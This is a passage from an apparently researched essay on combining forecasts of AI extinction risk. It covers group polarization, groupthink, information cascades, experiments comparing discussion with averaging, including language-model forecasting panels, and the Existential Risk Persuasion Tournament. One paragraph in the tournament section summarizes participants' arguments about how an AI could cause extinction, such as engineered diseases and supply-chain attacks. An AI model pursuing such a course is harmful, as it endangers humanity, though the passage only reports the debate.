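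An experimenter can separate the effects of hearing other people's arguments and learning their positions by letting people share only one or the other. In an ordinary discussion like those in Colorado, people share both at once.

The difference matters because new arguments can justify a more extreme forecast. Suppose five forecasters start from a prior of 50%, and each has one independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Each forecasts 60%. When they share their evidence, the odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and all five should move to about 88%. But if all five had read the same article, they should stay at 60%, even if each explains it in their own words.

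Even independent evidence can mislead if the panel is one-sided. Suppose five other forecasters each have equally strong evidence against the event, with a likelihood ratio of 2/3, and so forecast 40%. All ten together should forecast 50%. If an organizer instead puts the two groups of five in separate rooms, and each panel pools its evidence as before, the original five reach 88% and the other five reach 12%.

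Both panels multiplied correctly but ignored how the organizer chose them. If the organizer could have found five people leaning toward "yes" whatever the truth was, the others' leaning that way isn't evidence, and each member of the first panel should stay at 60%. Real arguments vary in quality, so a like-minded panel can still learn from an argument that is stronger than its members expected. But they shouldn't become more confident just because they hear many arguments for their own side.

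Social comparison gives people much less reason to change their forecasts. Another person's forecast can be evidence of what they know, as in Aumann's theorem, but a wish to be more worried or more skeptical than average is not evidence about AI.

### Groupthink

Janis wanted to know why capable advisers sometimes approve terrible plans. He studied four American failures: the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and the escalations of the Korean and Vietnam Wars. He compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, and later added the Watergate cover-up as another failure. He theorized that members of a close-knit group under stress come to care more about agreeing than about examining their options.

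Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviews the theory and the research on it. Janis eventually proposed seven causes:

- a cohesive group
- isolation from outsiders
- a leader who promotes a preferred option
- no methodical way of making decisions
- members with similar ideologies
- stress from an outside threat
- low self-esteem, for example after a recent failure

He also listed eight symptoms:

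- a feeling of invulnerability
- unquestioned belief in the group's morality
- explaining away warnings
- stereotyped views of opponents
- self-censorship
- an illusion that everyone agrees
- pressure on dissenters
- "mindguards", members who keep unwelcome information from the group

The group then considers too few alternatives, neglects risks and makes little use of outside experts.

The case studies can't test the theory well. Janis knew how each decision had turned out, and anyone who looks for suppressed doubts in a famous disaster will probably find some. Cohesion, which Janis considered the most important cause, also doesn't distinguish the failed decisions from the successful ones. The psychologist Clark McCauley reanalyzed the cases in 1989, counting the missile crisis as two decisions. All eight decisions came from cohesive groups, but McCauley classified only six of them as groupthink.

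Esser found only eleven laboratory studies of groupthink, and they gave little support to the idea that cohesion causes it. In one of them, by Leana, members of non-cohesive groups censored themselves more than members of cohesive groups. A separate analysis of nine experiments found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality.

The evidence about leaders is better. In several experiments, groups with directive leaders mentioned fewer facts or considered fewer solutions. In some of these experiments, researchers gave each member facts that the others lacked, as in a hidden profile, to see what people held back. There is also some evidence that poor decision procedures make things worse.

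No experiment has tested the whole groupthink model. Each experiment covered a few of the causes and a few of the symptoms, and the symptoms are hard to measure. On one commercial questionnaire, the reliability of the scales for individual symptoms ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect consistency. Esser thought it was too early to say whether the theory was right. Thirteen years later, Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, still found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables.

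On a forecasting panel, a chair who announces a number early is probably a bigger danger than members who like each other. In Leana's experiment, groups tended to accept a directive leader's solution when the leader stated it early, but members privately agreed with it less. Anonymous final forecasts, as in Delphi, would reveal that kind of disagreement. They wouldn't help if the leader had persuaded the members, and McCauley thought members had come to believe in the decision in four of the six groupthink cases.

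### Seeing other people's numbers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied social influence without leaders, arguments or friendships. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student sat alone in a cubicle, answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between answers, the students saw the group's average, all 12 individual answers, or nothing.

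When students could see other people's answers, their own became much more alike, but the group's combined answer did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. If 12 answers are sorted from lowest to highest, the truth is ideally in the middle, with six answers on each side. Seeing others' answers left it about one place closer to the edge. A government that consulted such a group would see experts who nearly agreed, and might not realize that the truth could lie outside their range. The students also became more confident relative to those who saw no other answers, much as forecasters in the IDEA tournament did.

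"Undermine" is a little strong, though. The identity that explains why averaging helps also implies that if the variance of the answers falls and the mean's error stays the same, the members' average error must fall. Becker (2018) notes in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that a reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this. Seeing other people's answers helped the individual students, even if it did little for someone who planned to average their answers anyway.

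The groups' combined error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average, but Lorenz and colleagues suspect this was an artifact of the questions. A few students gave enormous answers, which raised the arithmetic mean. On the murder question, the arithmetic mean of the first answers was 838, while the geometric mean was 174 and the truth was 198. The researchers measured the groups' accuracy with the geometric mean but showed the students the arithmetic mean. This pulled most of them upward, which happened to be toward the truth.

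Estimates of small probabilities are lopsided in the same way. The members of the imaginary panel in the first section gave extinction from AI probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. If the organizer shows them their mean of 17% and everyone moves halfway toward it, the mean doesn't change, but the median rises from 5% to 11% and the logarithmic pool rises from 4.4% to 15%, even though nobody has learned anything about AI. If the organizer shows them the median instead, the mean falls.

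### Who influences whom

Other researchers doubted that the Zurich result was typical. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls it surprising, citing earlier work in which feedback improved accuracy whether it consisted of statistics or arguments.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) argued that the result depends on who can see whose answers. They asked people in networks of 40 to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone answered alone, then revised twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. They compared two kinds of network, with 13 groups of each, and ran eight control groups whose members revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

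In the evenly connected networks, each person saw the average of four others. The table gives errors in standard deviations of the initial answers, so lower is better:

| | First answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, evenly connected | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Group mean, evenly connected | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Individuals, control | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Group mean, control | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The group mean improved in 12 of the 13 evenly connected groups, by about 11% on average. This gain is small enough that an experiment the size of the Zurich one could easily have missed it.

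The group's mean improved because people whose first answers were less accurate tended to change them more, which pulled the mean toward the more accurate people's answers. This tendency held even after the researchers accounted for how far each person was from the average they saw (a correlation of 0.25). Each person's answer counted equally in four other people's averages, so if everyone had moved the same fraction of the way toward the average they saw, the group's mean would have stayed where it was.

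A panel can't count on this pattern, because the reef study of the IDEA protocol didn't find it. On AI risk, people may keep their forecasts because they know more, but also because they have defended those forecasts in public for years.

In the centralized networks, one person saw the average of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. The error of the mean fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central person's answer was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it wasn't. The central person was on the right side in 30 of 57 cases, about as often as chance would predict. Choosing someone who had been accurate before wouldn't have helped much, because accuracy on one kind of question was almost unrelated to accuracy on another (correlations of 0.03 to 0.04). A superforecaster at the center might do better on short-range political questions, where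 track records predict accuracy.

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which models the Zurich experiment, concludes that social influence can't be called helpful or harmful in general, because its effect depends on the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy. Any change to a crowd's mean makes it worse if the mean is already exactly right, but one influential person with a high estimate may help a lot if everyone else's is far too low.

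### How a cascade starts

People can also copy each other for good reasons and still all be wrong. Suppose people take turns saying publicly whether an event is more likely than not. The prior is 50%, and each person has private evidence that points to the right answer two times out of three, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2 or 1/2.

1. Ann's evidence favors "yes", so she says yes.
2. Ben's evidence also favors "yes", so he says yes too. (If it had favored "no", it would have canceled out Ann's. Assume that people then go with their own evidence.)
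3. Carla's evidence favors "no". But she can infer that Ann and Ben both had evidence for "yes", so her odds are 2 × 2 × 1/2 = 2, and she says yes.
4. Dev knows that Carla would have said yes whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as she was, and says yes as well.

Everyone after Dev does the same, creating an *information cascade*. A hundred people may agree, but their answers reflect only two people's evidence. With these numbers, the cascade settles on the wrong answer 20% of the time, while a majority of 101 private votes would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

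Exact probabilities prevent such a cascade. Carla would say 67% if her evidence favored "no" and 89% if it favored "yes", so Dev could tell which she had seen. A yes-or-no answer or a rounded "likely" would hide the difference. Collecting first forecasts before panelists see each other's also prevents a cascade within the panel, but it can't undo one that started earlier. Several panelists may already have moved toward the published forecasts of famous researchers, who may have influenced one another.

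Real people may be slower to follow others than Carla is. *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2025) reports an experiment in which people had a private clue and could see their neighbors' past guesses. They reacted too little to new information, even when everyone could see everyone else's guesses. This should make cascades form more slowly, but good evidence should also spread more slowly.

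### Like-minded panels and opposed camps

Like-minded panels should be the most prone to polarization, because one-sided arguments and social comparison push everyone the same way. If AI skeptics at 0.12% and concerned forecasters at 20% met separately, we would expect the skeptics to go lower and the concerned forecasters to go higher, widening the gap even if both groups argued carefully. Groupthink is also more likely in like-minded panels, particularly with a forceful chair, because a lone doubter has nobody to back them up.

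In a panel with both camps, each side hears the other's arguments, so the panel is less likely to drift to an extreme unless one camp is much larger. Self-censorship should also be less of a problem because everyone can see that people disagree. The Colorado experiment had no mixed groups, so it doesn't show how well mixing works.

Seeing each other's numbers should pull opposed camps toward the middle even if nobody learns anything, so an organizer who sees them converge should ask what new evidence or argument changed people's minds. If the camps stay apart, pressure to conform to the whole panel probably isn't the reason, but pressure within each camp could be. People may compare themselves mainly with their own side, as team identity may have led some XPT participants to do. A cascade within each camp could also leave two large groups whose views rest on the original judgments of a few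 people.

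## Tests of discussion against averaging

An organizer choosing between averaging and discussion needs to know whether a group's combined forecast after discussion is more accurate than the average of the forecasts its members would have made alone. Researchers have often tested the easier question of whether people who discuss a question do better than a single person who doesn't. A plain average usually beats a single person too, so that comparison can't show whether discussion is better than averaging.

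### Teams in the Good Judgment Project

The IARPA tournament that tested the IDEA protocol also produced the best-known experiment on forecasting teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Good Judgment Project, the winning research group, randomly assigned its forecasters to different ways of working. In the first year, some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams of up to 25, whose members shared articles and criticized each other's reasoning on a website.

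Over two years, participants forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office before 2012. These are the average scores in the first year for people who had no training in probability:

| | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| In a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

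(Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so on a yes-or-no question their Brier scores are twice as large as the ones used so far, and always answering 50% scores 0.5.)

In a question's first week, team members were 5% more accurate than people working alone, and in its last week they were 29% more accurate. Teams updated their forecasts slightly more often, but their advantage remained when the researchers controlled for the number of updates and the date of the first forecast.

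Each number in the table is the average score of individuals, and as with Delphi, individuals can become more accurate just by moving toward the group's mean. So the experiment shows that joining a team helps a forecaster, but not that averaging a team's forecasts beats averaging the same number of independent ones.

It also can't isolate discussion, because team members received extra training in explaining forecasts and giving constructive criticism. Participants could also choose which questions to answer and when. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers summarizes the objection that some people may have looked more accurate than they were because they picked easier questions. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reanalyzed the data with a model of each person's underlying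 ability. In their best-fitting models, controlling for such differences reduced, largely eliminated, or in some cases reversed the effects of teams and training. The original analysis had already partly addressed this problem by comparing people question by question, so it isn't obvious which side is right.

In the second year, Mellers and colleagues put the 60 best forecasters into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. Their average score in the last week of a question was 0.07, compared with 0.16 for ordinary teams. But they also made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6, and no superforecasters worked alone for comparison, so we can't tell how much of their accuracy came from talent, effort or working together.

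### Markets and small groups

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people in the same tournament either to trade in a prediction market, where the price serves as the group's probability, or to state probabilities, alone or in teams. The market price was more accurate than the simple mean of the stated probabilities. The team forecasts beat the market only after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the combined forecast for over- or underconfidence.

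A market price is a stronger baseline than a single person, but traders see the price and react to it, so it isn't an average of independent answers. The result also suggests that a good formula is still useful after people have talked.

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of 5,180 people questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the baseline, which was the average of the thousands of initial answers.

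Twenty people beating thousands is less surprising once you account for correlated errors. If the correlation is 0.1, then by Clemen and Winkler's formula 5,180 people are worth only about 10 independent ones, and 20 people are worth about 7. Discussion only has to make up that difference, and it can draw on methods that averaging can't, such as remembering the height of a similar building, or guessing the number of floors and multiplying by the height of a floor. Because the groups didn't talk to each other, a mistake in one couldn't spread to the rest, and averaging could still cancel it out.

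These were factual questions, so somebody in the group might have known part of the answer. Dezecache and colleagues (2022) studied predictions instead. *Democratic forecast* reports that small groups predicted the future better than both individuals and crowds.

### Language models that read each other's forecasts

Researchers can run cleaner experiments with language models, since they can record a model's independent forecast, show it other forecasts and ask again. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, did this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each model in a group of three forecast a question independently, then read all three forecasts with their reasons and answered again. Schneider and Schramm compared the group's median forecast before and after this exchange, so the baseline is a combination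 of independent forecasts.

They measured accuracy by *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.69.

| Group | Information | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
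| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

When different models had the same information, log loss fell by 0.020, or about 4%. That is roughly like raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. Copies of the same model gained nothing and may have become slightly worse.

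The evidence for even this small gain is fairly weak. Schneider and Schramm ran four tests and didn't adjust for the number of tests. With the simplest adjustment, a p-value would have to be below 0.0125 to count as significant, and theirs was 0.017.

Still, the copies are a useful control because they also had a second chance to think about the question. If the different models really did improve, a second look alone probably doesn't explain it. Models trained by different companies may notice different mistakes, though Kim and colleagues found that they also make many of the same ones.

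Schneider and Schramm's experiment couldn't test whether discussion helps by pooling private evidence. They had Gemini condense comments from Metaculus into three pieces of information per question, and expected models with different pieces to gain the most from discussion. But even models that received all three pieces were not significantly more accurate than models that received none, so the models had little useful information to share.

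### InfoDelphi

Private evidence is central to InfoDelphi, the system of three GPT-5.4-mini agents described earlier, which Li and colleagues released in July 2026. A search algorithm ranks the documents by relevance to the question. All three agents get the top half, and the system distributes the rest in turn, giving each document to only one agent.

Li and colleagues compared it with other methods on the same 375 questions. These are ordinary Brier scores, where always answering 50% scores 0.25:

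| Method | Type | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent without documents | Single | 0.201 |
| One agent with all documents, reasoning step by step | Single | 0.216 |
| Mean of five such answers | Average | 0.221 |
| Median of five independent agents with all documents | Average | 0.245 |
| InfoDelphi's agents before discussion | Average | 0.206 |
| Three agents with all documents | Discussion | 0.202 |
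| InfoDelphi | Discussion | 0.178 |

The fairest comparison is between InfoDelphi's agents before and after discussion, where the score improved from 0.206 to 0.178, or 14%. Some of the other baselines look suspiciously weak. The median of five agents barely beat always answering 50%, and a single agent did better with no documents than with all of them.

Li and colleagues then changed one feature at a time:

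| Change to InfoDelphi | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.178 |
| Agents exchange numbers without reasons | 0.211 |
| Third round of forecasts | 0.196 |
| Plain mean of the final forecasts | 0.196 |
| All documents shared | 0.193 |
| Only 30% of documents shared | 0.191 |
| Documents dealt out at random | 0.188 |

They conclude that splitting up the evidence is essential. But when they ran the full system three times, its average score was 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the score of 0.178 seems to have come from a lucky run. Compared with 0.189, sharing all the documents makes almost no difference, though leaving out the reasons still makes one. Averaged over the three runs, discussion improved the score by 9%, from 0.208 to 0.189.

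The formula for combining forecasts also matters. InfoDelphi averages log-odds and weights each agent by the distance of its log-odds from zero. An agent at 50% therefore gets no weight, and forecasts of 80% and 50% combine to 80%. This works much like extremizing. The forecasts of the three agents who discussed with all the documents were combined with only a plain mean. With a plain mean too, InfoDelphi scores 0.196, hardly better than their 0.202.

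In one published example, three agents forecast whether buyers would commit between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to a sale of a cryptocurrency called Monad. Two had read about a record-breaking sale and said 97% and 93%. The third had a page from the exchange showing commitments of $276 million and said 1%. After reading its reason, the other two also said 1%. Any ordinary average of the first answers would have been badly wrong.

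However, this was closer to looking up an answer than to forecasting. The researchers excluded documents dated after each market's official resolution, but the outcome is often known before then. For a similar question, an agent cited a page stating that the market had resolved to "No". In another case, all three agents had evidence that Google had launched Gemini 3.0 on November 18, but they gave a probability above 90% that it would launch on November 28 because they misread that date as a deadline. They corrected this after receiving each other's reasons. Discussion helped them interpret the evidence, but someone forecasting events decades away can't look up the outcome.

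### Can exchanging numbers alone add information?

Li and colleagues also argue theoretically that agents who exchange only numbers can never gain information. Their argument relies on the *data processing inequality*, a theorem about chains in which each step depends only on the one before. For example, if someone summarizes a report, and a second person summarizes that summary without seeing the report, the second summary can't contain more information about the reported events than the first. Li and colleagues treat an agent's forecasts as such a chain, in which the agent's evidence determines its first forecast, the first forecast determines the second, and so on. They conclude that the forecasts can only lose information about the outcome.

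But the second forecast depends on more than the first. An InfoDelphi agent keeps its documents in every round and also receives numbers based on documents it has never seen.

An example with two doctors shows what is wrong with the argument. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of being ill, and each doctor runs a different test that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each doctor then forecasts either 80% or 20%. If they exchange only these numbers, and each knows how the other's test works, they can combine the forecasts by multiplying the odds. Two forecasts of 80% become 94%, two of 20% become 6%, and one of each becomes 50%. Their expected Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.12, and the information each doctor's forecast carries about the patient rises from 0.28 bits to 0.46, although neither has given a reason. Aumann's ideal reasoners learn from each other's announcements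 in the same way.

The theorem implies that a closed panel of agents can't end up with more information than the agents had between them at the start. That limit applies equally when they exchange reasons, because they work out their reasons from the same documents. So the theorem gives no grounds for preferring reasons to numbers.

The practical grounds for exchanging reasons are better. A forecaster's number helps listeners only if they can work out the evidence behind it, but a forecaster who gives reasons can state that evidence directly. In InfoDelphi, agents that exchanged only numbers scored 0.211, no better than the 0.206 they scored without any exchange. But the published prompts never tell an agent that the others have read different documents, and an agent would need that information to use their numbers well.

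People have been more accurate when they saw others' numbers without reasons. In the Good Judgment Project, those who saw other forecasts were more accurate than those who didn't, although this comparison was of individuals' accuracy. In the networks that Becker and colleagues studied, participants saw only averages, and the group's mean improved by about 11%.

### How accurate AI forecasters are now

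Claims that AI forecasts much worse than people mostly date from 2025 or earlier. Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots, usually ten, taking the median of each team's forecasts on yes-or-no questions. A negative score means that the bots were less accurate:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
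| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found that the professionals were clearly ahead of the bots (p = 0.00001). In the two 2026 seasons, the difference was not statistically significant. Wilson reports that individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten last summer, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Averaging seems to help the bots catch up. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while medians of two to ten bots scored around −2.

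Results on ForecastBench have been similar. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found that superforecasters were still ahead when GPT-4.5 was the best model tested. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Robert de Neufville, who now works with a company that builds AI forecasters, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

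Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* says that the human forecasts date from 2024 and come from superforecasters who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. If so, ForecastBench compares AI systems with a median of mostly independent human forecasts. Superforecasters who could discuss the questions might do better, but the dispute over the Good Judgment Project's data makes it hard to say by how much.

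Another complaint is that AI systems may be copying. About half of the debate concerns questions taken from prediction markets, for which ForecastBench gives the systems the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that as of August 11 no entrant had reliably beaten the price it was given, after correcting for the number of entrants tested, and neither had the superforecasters' median.

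By November 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best people on ordinary short-range questions. Alexander (2026) goes a little further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying they equal or beat top human performance. These systems were mostly specialized, and general models like ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind. AI has been weaker on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

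Both people and AI systems have also kept underestimating AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. AI solved one before the year ended. A good general forecasting record may not help much in this field. In the XPT, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

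### When discussion added accuracy

Discussion helped most reliably when people or models gave reasons as well as numbers and differed in their evidence, as with the Monad sale, or in how they interpreted it. The members of Schneider and Schramm's mixed groups all had the same information, but the groups still seem to have gained a little from discussion.

As in the IDEA groups, Good Judgment team members who wrote more comments were more accurate, with correlations of about 0.2 in both years, though again this may only reflect how conscientious they were. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, which analyzed forecasting teams' conversations, found that teams did better when they were more cooperative and when they reasoned explicitly in probabilities. Discussion may also help people keep up with the news, which would explain why the Good Judgment teams' advantage grew over the life of a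 question. A panel that meets once would miss most of that benefit.

InfoDelphi's agents scored worse after three rounds of discussion than after two, perhaps because they had already shared what they knew and were only converging. The difference is small enough that it could be chance. Navajas and colleagues kept several small groups apart and averaged their answers, which gives people the benefits of discussion while limiting how far one group's mistake can spread.

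Discussion also can't supply evidence that nobody has. In 2011, Good Judgment forecasters estimated the chance that a confrontation involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at around 20% and lowered their estimates as months passed without such a death. Then, on December 11, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer with a piece of broken glass, and the killing counted. On a scale where 2 is the worst possible score, trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

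## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had 169 people forecast threats to humanity and argue about them, to see whether those who disagreed could persuade each other. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that the project began in the summer of 2021, when COVID-19 had made catastrophes feel less remote and many people were quoting the risk estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Those estimates were one person's, and Karger and Philip Tetlock couldn't find a systematic survey of a large group's views on all these risks.

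### Who took part

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of FRI's posts reverse these numbers, including one that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. But that post's table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI, so there can't have been only 80 of them.

To find experts, FRI approached people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change. It also asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and analysts used the applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert in each field.

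Neither group was a random sample. Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away because they were busy trying to reduce the risks. Both absences would make the gap between the groups look smaller than it is. But the gap probably also looked larger because about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about extinction.

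### Four stages

Participants forecast the same questions several times:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions online and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and they argued and revised again.
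4. Each merged team read the forecasts and reasons of other teams, and its members gave their final answers.

As in Delphi, the first stage recorded what people thought before anyone could influence them. The second stage put like-minded people together, which could have pushed the two groups further apart before they met.

Every participant had to answer the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. They explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words in total. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023).

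In Hadshar's summary of what the teams wrote about AI, the less worried participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organize. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. They also expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI away from critical systems. The more worried participants listed ways it could happen, such as engineered diseases or attacks on supply chains, and pointed out that an AI might need to succeed only once. They expected companies to hand critical systems over to AI anyway because doing so would be much more efficient.

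### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

FRI paid for accuracy, persuasion and predictions of other people's forecasts. For the short-run questions, it set money aside to reward accurate forecasts in 2024 and 2030. For persuasion, teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

Few people will think harder today for $10 paid in 2100, so for the long-run questions FRI used a form of reciprocal scoring, as Karger and colleagues had recommended for existential-risk tournaments in March 2022. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast.

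Suppose a forecaster has to predict the median answer of careful people who have the same evidence she has. If she thinks the evidence supports 2%, she should expect their median to be about 2% too. Her best way to earn more is to study the question harder, just as it would be if FRI could pay her for being right about 2100.

This depends on what she expects the group to do. If everyone expected everyone else to write 50% without thinking, writing 50% would win. Karger's example is predicting what a random person in New York would say about a complicated topic, where 50% may be the best answer whatever you believe. That is why FRI asked people to predict what superforecasters and experts would say.

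Karger and his coauthors tested the idea on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions whose answers they could check. They paid one third for accuracy and another third for matching the forecasts of a group of superforecasters, and gave the rest no incentive. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group.

The method is less convincing when people already know they disagree. An AI specialist who believes the risk is 20%, but knows most superforecasters say less than 1%, earns more by predicting less than 1%. She is then rewarded for knowing what superforecasters think, and her knowledge of AI hardly matters. FRI's headline figures come from participants' own forecasts, for which they were not directly rewarded.

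### The forecasts for 2100

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Extinction included any case where fewer than 5,000 people survive. These are the medians for 2100:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
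| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from asteroids and other natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The first two rows include all the experts, while the AI rows include only the 29 or 30 who specialize in AI. A nuclear weapons expert's forecast therefore counts toward the 6% for extinction from any cause, but not toward the 3% for extinction from AI.

The groups agreed almost exactly about natural causes. Karger takes this as evidence that experts don't just give higher numbers to everything. People can use the historical record to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but there is no such record for AI.

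Specialists and superforecasters disagreed almost as much, proportionally, about extinction from nuclear war as about extinction from AI. The AI specialists' forecast was about eight times the superforecasters', and the nuclear specialists' was about seven times. If a government multiplied each group's probabilities by the number of lives at stake, the two estimates of expected deaths would therefore differ by almost as large a factor for nuclear war as for AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Leaving aside natural causes, that is true in percentage points, with a gap of 2.6 points on AI and about 0.4 on nuclear war. The AI gap is wider in points mainly because both groups thought AI was more likely to cause extinction.

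For AI, the groups disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future:

| Extinction from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Ratio | 200 | 37 | 8 |

The disagreement was partly, but not mostly, about how soon very capable AI would arrive. The median superforecaster expected an advanced AI system by 2060 and the median expert by 2046, which isn't a huge difference. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked people to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labor, or would transform the economy just as much. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high as the superforecasters'. (These medians differ from the ones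 above because not everyone answered the survey.)

The two groups disagreed less about how to divide resources among the risks. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only in the survey after the tournament, when FRI asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks.

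### What four months of argument changed

FRI can compare people's first private forecasts with their final ones. On extinction from AI by 2100, the medians moved like this:

| | First forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI specialists | 6% | 3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Ratio | 12 | 8 |

The gap halved in percentage points, but this is weak evidence that deliberation succeeded. The superforecasters lowered their forecasts, moving away from the specialists, and the gap shrank only because the specialists lowered theirs by more. In log-odds, it shrank by less than a fifth.

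The discussion lowered the arithmetic mean of the two medians from 3.25% to 1.7%, and their logarithmic pool from 1.8% to 1.1%. Nobody can check whether this made the combined forecast more accurate.

Karger is cautious even about the specialists' change. It is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent, and people who have spent months arguing in the same teams don't make independent forecasts. The specialists may also have been reacting to the news, since AI safety was getting more attention at the time. Overall, Karger concludes that persuasion was "largely a wash".

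*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion. Neither side materially changed the other's views, even though FRI paid people to be persuasive. The most active participants rarely changed their minds either. FRI later had a smaller group argue only about AI, partly because critics thought tournament participants had too many topics to engage properly with any.

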